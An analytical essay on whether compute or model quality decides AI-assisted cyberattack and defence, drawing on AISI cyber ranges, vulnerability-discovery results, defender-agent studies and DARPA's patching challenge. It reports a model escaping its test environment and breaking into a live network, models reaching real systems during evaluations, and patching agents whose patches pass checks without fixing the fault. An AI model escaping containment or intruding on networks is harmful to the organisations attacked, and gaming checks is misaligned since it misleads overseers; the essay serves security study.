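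In May 2026, Anthropic published the results of a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. If the unchecked ones are similar, the search found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

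A reviewer facing these candidates is far better off than the specialist with four right answers among 200. Human review still limited progress, and Anthropic calls it "the rate limiting step" in its own ledger. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers five months into the project. Slow patching adds to the backlog. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The outside reviews partly address this objection, but they cover only the candidates that reviewers had reached.

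### Better model or bigger budget?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between exploiting software flaws and finding them, two abilities that headlines had conflated. On an index built from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). For finding flaws, Epoch AI could not tell how much of the gain came from the model. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and a surge in spending on an older model might also have sharply increased findings.

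Results vary between organisations. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with 5 to 10 in a normal month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). That increase combines the effects of better models and a special effort. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos went deeper than those had.

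It is unclear whether older models could have found the Mythos flaws with enough compute. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models recognised several of them, but those models were shown code that had already been picked out, which skips the first and often hardest step of the search. In the LessWrong discussion around *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a critic of AISLE cites an experiment by the code-scanning company Semgrep in which even leading models missed the flaws when they had to search without hints. The critic adds that AISLE's small models had rediscovered a simpler flaw in FreeBSD but not the one in OpenBSD. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* accepts that existing models can find many serious zero-days with more compute and direction, but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether these are the same ones Mythos found.

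Irregular's tests hold the targets fixed, which makes for a cleaner comparison between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave two OpenAI models the same 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

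Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol 34. Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database system, and its successful runs cost substantially less at the same price per token. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels were evidently rough. Some targets also had protections turned off. For example, an exploit for a browser's JavaScript engine would normally have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Even so, changing the model more than doubled the number of challenges solved, a much larger effect than Codex got from raising the cap fourfold. Neither model made progress against the best-protected targets.

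*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace and type of discoveries. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run commands remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this difference largely reflects where researchers point their agents, and says that public data undercounts AI's discoveries.

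In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Overall exploitation still rose, from 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026. Google suggests that most of the increase comes from flaws that were already public. Attackers may have started searching in those cases because defenders had discovered the flaws.

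### Few flaws or many?

In a 2014 speech, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each fix noticeably shrinks the stock if they are sparse, but changes almost nothing if they are dense. Geer proposed that the US government buy up flaws at ten times the going price and publish them, which could only work if they are sparse. Schneier had asked the same question earlier that year in *The Atlantic*, in an essay on whether US intelligence should fix the flaws it finds or exploit them. He thought flaws seemed to be plentiful. If so, rival searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing a flaw will rarely remove one that a rival could have used.

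In a simple model, a program has N flaws that current methods can find, all equally easy to find. A defender finds and fixes d of them, while an attacker independently searches the original code. On average, the defender will have fixed a fraction d/N of the flaws the attacker finds. Fixing 50 flaws therefore makes half of the attacker's finds useless if N is 100, but only one in 200 if N is 10,000.

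Fixing most flaws protects the defender less than the share fixed suggests. If the defender has fixed 90 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds ten at random, the chance that at least one still works is about two in three. To make the attacker's search useless, the defender must fix nearly everything the attacker can find. This is feasible when there are few flaws, but even a large lead in compute will not achieve it when there are many.

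Two studies from 2017 measured how often separate searchers find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers and other widely used software and put the figure at 15% to 20%. An attacker with ten secret flaws would lose about one every two years at the first rate, and between one and two every year at the second. The RAND study covered flaws that people had kept secret, while *Taking Stock* used public records of products that many researchers were searching at once. Neither rate looks high enough for a defender to eliminate attackers' secret flaws by searching alone.

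Both figures come from human searchers, who have different habits and tools. Two sides that run the same model on the same code may well find more of the same flaws, but there is little direct evidence for this. VulnCheck reports that Anthropic's ledger lists 202 fixed findings and a larger number that were withdrawn or duplicates. That would fit a high rate of rediscovery, but the larger category also includes findings withdrawn for other reasons, and a duplicate of an old report doesn't show which flaws attackers know about.

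The Linux kernel still seems to have many flaws to find. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University compared a student team's results with the 479 kernel flaws that a newspaper had credited to Mythos. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* reports that the team found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after improving the workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could report them.

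The overlap between two such lists would give an estimate of the total. If searches that find 479 and 1,000 flaws have 400 in common, N is about 1,200 under the model above; if they have only 40 in common, N is about 12,000. Both estimates would probably be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both searches will pick up the easy ones. This also helps a defender who searches first, since a search that uses little compute removes the same flaws that a poorly funded attacker would have found.

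Searches of curl seem to have already turned up most of the flaws that current models can find. But the number left to find depends on the searcher as well as the code. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD's oldest code had been declining, a sign that fewer were left. Twenty years later, Mythos found several dozen more problems in OpenBSD for under $20,000. A defender who has searched thoroughly with one model therefore has to search again when a better one appears, and is exposed if an attacker gets that model first.

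New code also keeps adding flaws. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, writing for WeLiveSecurity, hopes that developers will use the same models to remove flaws from their software before release, so that discoveries eventually peak and decline. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous period in which attackers search software that defenders have not yet hardened. Defenders can have little time to respond. In an early example from Google's report, an AI system found a flaw in a remote-access product. Within four days of the flaw's public disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week.

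## Breaking into networks

Exploiting a software flaw is usually only the start of a break-in. To steal a company's research data, the attacker must get from a machine that faces the internet to the one holding the data. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages: studying the target, getting in, securing the foothold, obtaining login credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective, typically control of the network.

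A larger budget helps with a long chain of attack steps because the agent can recover from a failed step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If its first mistake ends the attempt, it completes the chain only 3% of the time (0.9^32). With a second try at each step, it succeeds 72% of the time (0.99^32), and with a third, 97%. The agent can also usually check whether each step worked, for example by seeing whether a password opens an account.

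Repeating a failed step takes far less work than starting again. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and can retry the step it failed, it needs about 36 tries on average to get through all 32 steps (32/0.9). If every failure sent it back to the beginning, it would need about 280 ((1 − 0.9^32)/(0.1 × 0.9^32)). The lower figure assumes that the agent can undo every mistake and has some chance of success at every step. An agent that crashes the one machine it needs can't try again, and a single step beyond its ability stops the attack however many tokens remain.

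### How far seven models got

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested models on two such chains. One is The Last Ones, the 32-step takeover of a company network that the proof-of-work essay relied on. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI planted a sequence of flaws in it, so a way through exists. The other chain has seven steps and targets a simulated industrial control system.

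The seven models came out between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the oldest, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

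The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack, so the last ten steps would take more than half the time. Step counts therefore make the agents look closer to finishing than they were. The hours are rough, since AISI elsewhere puts the whole attack at about 20. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

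Later models finished both ranges. Mythos had taken over the company network in three of ten attempts, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version did so in six of ten with the same 100 million tokens. The newer version also completed the industrial range, which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, though. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such tests.

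### A network with no planted way in

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and reported the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, helped review the design. The work took five months.

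Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. Each agent started without login credentials on a machine connected to the network. Its instructions contained only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems.

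| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

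Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually wins on this range. A model with a true success rate below 78% would produce such a streak less than 5% of the time. Showing a success rate of 95%, the level used above for a decisive advantage, would take 59 straight successes. Even that result would apply only to one defence that nobody was strengthening.

### Could GPT-5.6 Sol have bought its way in?

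The third premise is that compute, rather than model quality, is the scarce input. Zero Energy looks like strong evidence against this, because Sol failed every attempt while its successors succeeded every time. Sol is also a capable attacker. It nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) includes AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. As in antirez's trials, we can't tell from the failures alone whether Sol had a small chance of doing the original research that got the Astra models through, or none.

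The two Astra models were closer in quality. Both always succeeded, but GPT-6 Astra cost about two and a half times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra and took nearly three times as long. An attacker with the older model could get the same result by spending a few hundred dollars more, provided the extra day didn't matter.

Irregular compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attacks that require planning and recovery from failures. Sol succeeded 27% of the time on average and Astra 59%. If every scenario were equally hard for Sol, three attempts by Sol would match one by Astra (1 − 0.73^3 = 61%). Difficulty almost certainly varies, so Sol would need more than three attempts, and it may have no realistic chance on some scenarios.

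On The Last Ones, the eighteen months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 added 8.1 steps at a fixed token budget. If ten times the tokens gave Opus 4.6 a 59% gain, it would go from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, an increase of 5.8. At that rate, adding 8.1 steps would take roughly 25 times the tokens. GPT-4o would probably have needed even more, because 59% was the largest gain AISI measured and older models tend to gain less from extra tokens.

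More compute can therefore substitute for a better model when the weaker one already succeeds some of the time, and the extra compute can be cheap. For a target like Zero Energy, access to the better model looks more valuable than any compute budget AISI tried, although AISI was not trying to find the budget at which Sol would succeed.

### Nobody was watching the network

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the models available to the public. The range had automated protections but no security operations centre, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The test therefore cannot show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do damage on a live network.

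The agents also had an unintended head start because a configuration error gave them access to internal systems. They still had to obtain credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold inside the network. The results therefore mostly reflect the later stages of an intrusion and provide little evidence about getting in. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting inside and outside the network separately.

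Several other features of the range probably made the task easier. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. The systems had no patches from September 2026 or later, and the goal was narrow. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, which left the agents less to navigate but fewer ways in. AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the agents' results.

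The lack of defenders matters most because it changes how much a larger budget helps. On a range without defenders, extra tries only use more tokens, but when a defender is watching, each retry is another chance to be noticed. Suppose the defender has a 5% chance of noticing any single try. A 32-step attack needs 36 tries if the agent can repeat failed steps, so the defender has an 84% chance of noticing at least one (1 − 0.95^36). If the agent has to start over after each failure, detection is practically certain.

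A defender would also have had time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra never finished Zero Energy in under five hours, and its median run lasted into a second working day. A team that noticed the intruder within two hours could have disconnected the affected machines before any of the twelve runs succeeded.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI agents defend a network during an attack. Their AI attacker first faced no defending agents. It captured 67 of 164 hidden markers on MHBench, an open-source set of eight simulated networks, including every marker on the small and medium networks. The researchers then added agents that tightened machine settings, watched for intrusions and responded to them.

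The defense took one of three forms: one agent at a bottleneck in the network, a separate agent on every machine, or a single agent with full control of all the machines. On two MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the most effective arrangement cut the attacker's captures from 100% to zero. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. On a company network of 13 machines, the attacker still got in against a defender, but it advanced at a third of its undefended speed and captured 45% fewer machines than the 11 it had taken with no defender.

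A weaker model was sometimes enough for defence. The small model alias2-mini, which an organisation can run on its own computers, captured nothing as an attacker on MHBench. As a defender there, it stopped as many captures as Opus 4.6 and finished its initial work in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for Opus 4.6. On the company network, however, the attacker took 11 of 13 machines from alias2-mini, as many as with no defender. The model detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out.

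These results weaken the second premise, that a rival cannot cancel the gain by using more compute too. A defender with control of the machines stopped an attacker that would otherwise have won everything, and on some networks a much weaker model did so. But each MHBench session lasted only 60 minutes, so a defender could win by delaying the attacker, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed many hours for Zero Energy. The study dates from April 2026, before either Astra model. Counting captured machines also leaves out the disruption to a company's staff when a defender changes passwords and closes services.

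### What an attempt costs, and who can make one

The Decoder reports that, by AISI's figures, a range attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy works out to about $230 per 100 million tokens.

The proof-of-work essay put the cost of a Mythos attempt of the same length at $12,500, 147 times the Opus figure. Differences in list prices probably explain only part of the gap. Providers usually charge much less for text that an agent rereads, so an estimate that omits this discount can be many times too high.

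The price of one attempt can understate what an attacker must spend to succeed. Opus 4.6 never took over The Last Ones in ten attempts, so at $85 each an attacker would have spent $850 and still not controlled the network. The prices also leave out the difficulty of getting a model to cooperate. An attacker must either get past a public model's safeguards or use a less capable open-weight model.

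Still, these sums are small enough that cost would stop few attackers. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* draws the same conclusion from the $168 median. The low cost also makes an attacker's skill matter less. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* compares AI with the ready-made hacking tools that let people with little knowledge carry out attacks. The number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread, and AI will increase it dramatically, according to the essay.

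An interviewee from the British intelligence agency GCHQ is more cautious in BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, saying that AI lets more people attempt attacks and makes attackers faster but not necessarily smarter, and that human capability still matters. AISI's agents on The Last Ones, however, needed no skilled operator to benefit from more tokens. But the operator of a real attack also has to choose a victim, avoid being caught and use the stolen data, and none of the ranges tested any of this.

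### Attacks outside the laboratory in 2026

The fourth premise requires these abilities to carry over to real networks. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Booz Allen describes a more advanced case from July, the Hugging Face incident, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. AI agents can therefore complete intrusions outside a simulation, but these cases don't show how often criminals or states were using such agents.

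For some months, the surge in newly discovered flaws did not lead to a matching rise in attacks. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks. The same month, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase in the use of zero-days. Sanabria argued that opportunistic attackers had no reason to pay for new flaws because ones that were years old still worked well enough.

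The pattern still held in early November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. NCSC chief Richard Horne nevertheless warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

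Two weeks later, Google described state-backed groups and criminals who were already automating this work, using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions that take many steps (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining red-teaming software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

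The two British assessments in November conflict less than they first appear to. At the start of the month, officials compared exploitation with the surge in newly discovered flaws, while the later warning was about AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten key. Incidents that began in September may also have taken weeks to reach the agency. Martin's articles give no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

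The attackers the NCSC described mostly used compute to attack more targets rather than harder ones. At the prices above, $10,000 buys about 60 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, or about 8,400 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If one organisation in fifty has left open a known weakness that the cheaper model can exploit, trying 8,400 organisations once each would produce about 168 break-ins, and most of those organisations would never face a serious attack.

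An attacker who doesn't care which organisations they breach is almost certain to succeed somewhere. This doesn't amount to a decisive advantage over a particular organisation, which can protect itself by fixing the weakness. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools were easy to detect because they searched exhaustively, though future tools may be stealthier.

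The NCSC made a similar distinction between strong and weak targets in its 1 December response to Zero Energy, quoted by KBY Technologies. It cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of established security standards.

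## Investigating attacks and repairing software

Good security takes a lot of routine work, and AI agents can now do part of it. Security staff have to investigate alerts to find out whether an attacker has got in, write patches for newly discovered flaws, and install them on every affected machine. How much extra compute helps depends on the task. Investigators rarely get a clear sign that their conclusion is right. Programmers can test a patch, although bad patches sometimes pass. Installing patches mostly takes time, staff and permission to interrupt working systems.

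### Attack and investigation on one cost scale

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave the same models attack and investigation tasks, ran them with the same software, and measured the cost of both in dollars.

The attack tasks came from Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. The agent could run commands and Python code and submit up to three answers.

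The investigation tasks came from the first edition of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public contest from Splunk, which makes software that security teams use to search their logs. The contest has 31 scored questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agent could search the logs and pay for outside information, such as web searches or the ownership history of an internet domain. Correct answers earned up to 10,300 points in total. A wrong answer revealed a hint, which could reduce the question's value. For 23 of the questions, the agent also received the answers to earlier ones, so the test was closer to continuing an investigation than to starting one.

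Each model attempted every task three times, which makes 117 attack attempts and 93 investigation attempts. Most runs had a cap of $2.10 per attempt. To estimate results under a smaller budget, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The agents did not know their budgets, so the cap could not have affected how they planned.

| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) | Investigation score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain in points (95% interval) |
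|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 (0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

Extra spending improved Opus and DeepSeek far more on attack than on investigation. GPT-5.5 improved more on investigation, largely because it had already solved nearly all the attack tasks for less than $0.80 each. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained 4.0 points on investigation, but its attack runs had a cap of only $0.75, so we can't tell from them what a larger budget would have added.

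DeepSeek v4 Flash paid more for each further success on the attack tasks. Its first 89 successes cost an average of $0.34 each, and the 12 that came from going past $0.80 cost about $1.54 each. (The study's published costs per solved task are three times as high as figures calculated this way, because they divide the cost of all three rounds of attempts by the number of tasks solved in an average round.)

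### Did the investigators really get more compute?

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation does not scale with spending in the way that attack does, but the gains in percentage points exaggerate the contrast. Opus already had 91.3% of the investigation points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 percentage points more. With the larger budget, it eliminated 42% of its failures on the attack tasks and recovered 30% of its missing investigation points. For GPT-5.5, the two shares were almost equal, at about 30% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash showed a sharp difference, eliminating 43% of its attack failures but recovering none of its missing investigation points.

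The $0.80 limit also affected the two kinds of work differently, because on investigations it covered paid information as well as tokens. Buying one domain's ownership history cost $1.29, so any attempt that did so failed under the lower limit, however little the model had reasoned. Some of GPT-5.5's 6.9-point gain may therefore have come from buying information rather than from longer reasoning.

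In the one direct test of a larger investigation budget, Kassianik and colleagues reran DeepSeek v4 Flash with the spending cap doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per attempt. Its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, with an interval for the difference of −4.9 to +6.9 points. But the run with the higher cap cost less in total, at $39.29 compared with $43.50. The average attempt cost less than 50 cents under either cap, so most attempts probably ended for reasons other than money. Some reached a separate limit of 250 messages (14 of 93 attempts under the higher cap, up from 8). Raising the cap did not help this agent, but the test provides little evidence about what would happen if the agent actually spent more.

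GPT-5.5 provides a somewhat better test, because its total cost did rise, by 14%, when the researchers set it to reason harder. Its score rose by 0.4 points.

The choice of model mattered more than the budget. Opus had the highest investigation score and made about 6 tool calls per attempt, such as log searches. DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and scored 21 points lower, at a higher total cost. Making many calls did help on the attack tasks, where DeepSeek was still solving new tasks after more than 800 calls. Kassianik and colleagues explain that spending more on an attack lets the agent explore more and gives it more chances to recover from a false start. On an investigation, the extra money often goes to more searches after the agent has already missed the log entry that mattered.

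This fits the general pattern that retries help when something checks the answer. An investigator can build a convincing account of an incident on the wrong evidence and never learn of the mistake. BOTS is easier than real work in this respect, because the agent learns that its answer was wrong and gets a hint. In a security operations centre, agents would probably gain even less from repeated attempts unless a person or another system could tell them when they were wrong.

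### Refusals and verified accounts

Some models did badly on the attack tasks because they refused them. The study ended an attempt at the first refusal it detected and, on Cybench, generally counted the attempt as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack attempts before using any tools, so its score of 0% reflects its safeguards and doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 attempts and solved the other 11. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 and solved 77 of the remaining 78. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, never refused.

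Refusals were much rarer on investigations. Fable refused at some point in 5 of 93 attempts and Opus in 2, while the GPT models never did. The safeguards therefore limited attack work far more than this kind of defence. But defenders also need to write exploits, for example to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch has fixed it, and refusals would hinder that work too.

Around 20 July 2026, the researchers' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification, a check on who is using the models. They then ran the three GPT-5.6 models again:

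| Model | Attack, before verification | Attack, after | Investigation, before verification | Investigation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's attack score rose by 78 points with a verified account, about four times the largest gain from extra budget in the study. A defender or attacker who cannot get a model to cooperate may therefore gain more from a verified account than from spending any amount on tokens. Kassianik and colleagues do not attribute the whole change to verification, because the provider may have altered its systems between the two sets of runs.

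The investigation scores support that caution. All three fell by 12 to 14 points in ten days, and there is no obvious reason why verification would make a model worse at reading logs. The drop was larger than any gain from extra budget on the same questions, so comparisons between separate runs of the same model need a wide margin for drift. The $0.80 comparisons avoid this problem because each one uses a single set of runs.

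### Answers the models already knew

The BOTS questions have been public since 2017, and models may have met the answers in training. To check, Kassianik and colleagues asked six models the questions with no access to the logs or any other tool:

| Model | Question only | Question and earlier answers only | With logs and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
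| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three of the models earned at least half the points without seeing any log entries. The scores of Fable, Luna and Terra are better evidence of investigative skill, because these models could answer few questions without the logs.

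Memorized answers would also make compute look less useful than it is, because a model that remembers an answer needs little reasoning to give it, and a larger budget would not help. This may partly explain why Opus's gain on investigation was small. Kassianik and colleagues did not report the same check for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which gained nothing.

All the investigation results come from this one contest, which has only 31 questions, so the uncertainty is large. For example, the interval for Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 is 0.9 to 27.4 points. Later editions of BOTS cover a larger company intrusion and attacks on cloud services, but comparable results for several models are not yet available. The study provides fair evidence that extra spending often fails to improve an investigation, but it does not establish that investigation as a whole benefits less from compute than attack does.

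### Patches from seven machines

An agent that writes a patch gets better feedback than one that investigates an attack. It can apply the patch, repeat the attack to see whether it still works, and run the program's tests to see whether anything else has broken.

The largest test of automatic patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software, in which the organisers had placed 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

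DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney explains in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* that this figure covers successes of any kind, including proving that a flaw exists and judging whether a bug report is valid, so it is not the cost of a patch. The final round cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for models. At $152 each, that would mean about 2,360 successes, so the count probably includes duplicates. Dividing the total by the 43 different flaws patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, including the cost of finding it. Running one system alone would probably have cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often worked on the same ones.

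*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the teams' code and the competition's records. It found that the ranking by spending on models matched the final ranking except for two teams that were out of order. However, no team used up its budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models, and together the teams spent only 38% of the money available, which is a reason to doubt that compute won the competition.

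The better explanation is that some systems crashed, which stopped them from both spending and scoring. One challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed the systems that finished second and third. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 393 points against 219 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to differences in stability.

### When a bad patch passes

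Zhang and colleagues also gave two simple patching agents the same 63 flaws, along with an input that triggered each one. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Human experts then reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check:

| Agent | Patches that passed the checks | Wrong on expert review | Model cost | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | $119.53 | one person-week |
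| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | $221.69 | one person-week |

Some of the bad patches stopped the crash without removing the fault behind it. For example, if a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would limit how many times the loop could run. Others blocked only one of several routes to the flaw, or changed what the software did. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and another introduced a memory leak.

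More attempts would not solve this problem. If 38% of the patches that pass are wrong, an operator who generates many more and picks a passing one at random will still choose a wrong one about 38% of the time. An imperfect checker therefore limits what repeated sampling can achieve. This limit also explains why, in the table, a few hundred dollars of model use created two weeks of work for an expert.

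Compute can help if it goes into stricter checking of patches. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, the two highest-scoring teams, got the share of wrong patches down to 16% and 21%. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several attack inputs, had a model criticise it, or ran the patched program on many generated inputs to see whether it still crashed. Shellphish, which ran generated inputs for five minutes per patch, submitted no wrong patches. But it earned only about a third as many patching points as Team Atlanta, partly because of other technical problems, so its perfect record may partly reflect which flaws it attempted.

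Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but a patch can still pass every test and be wrong in a way nobody thought to test for.

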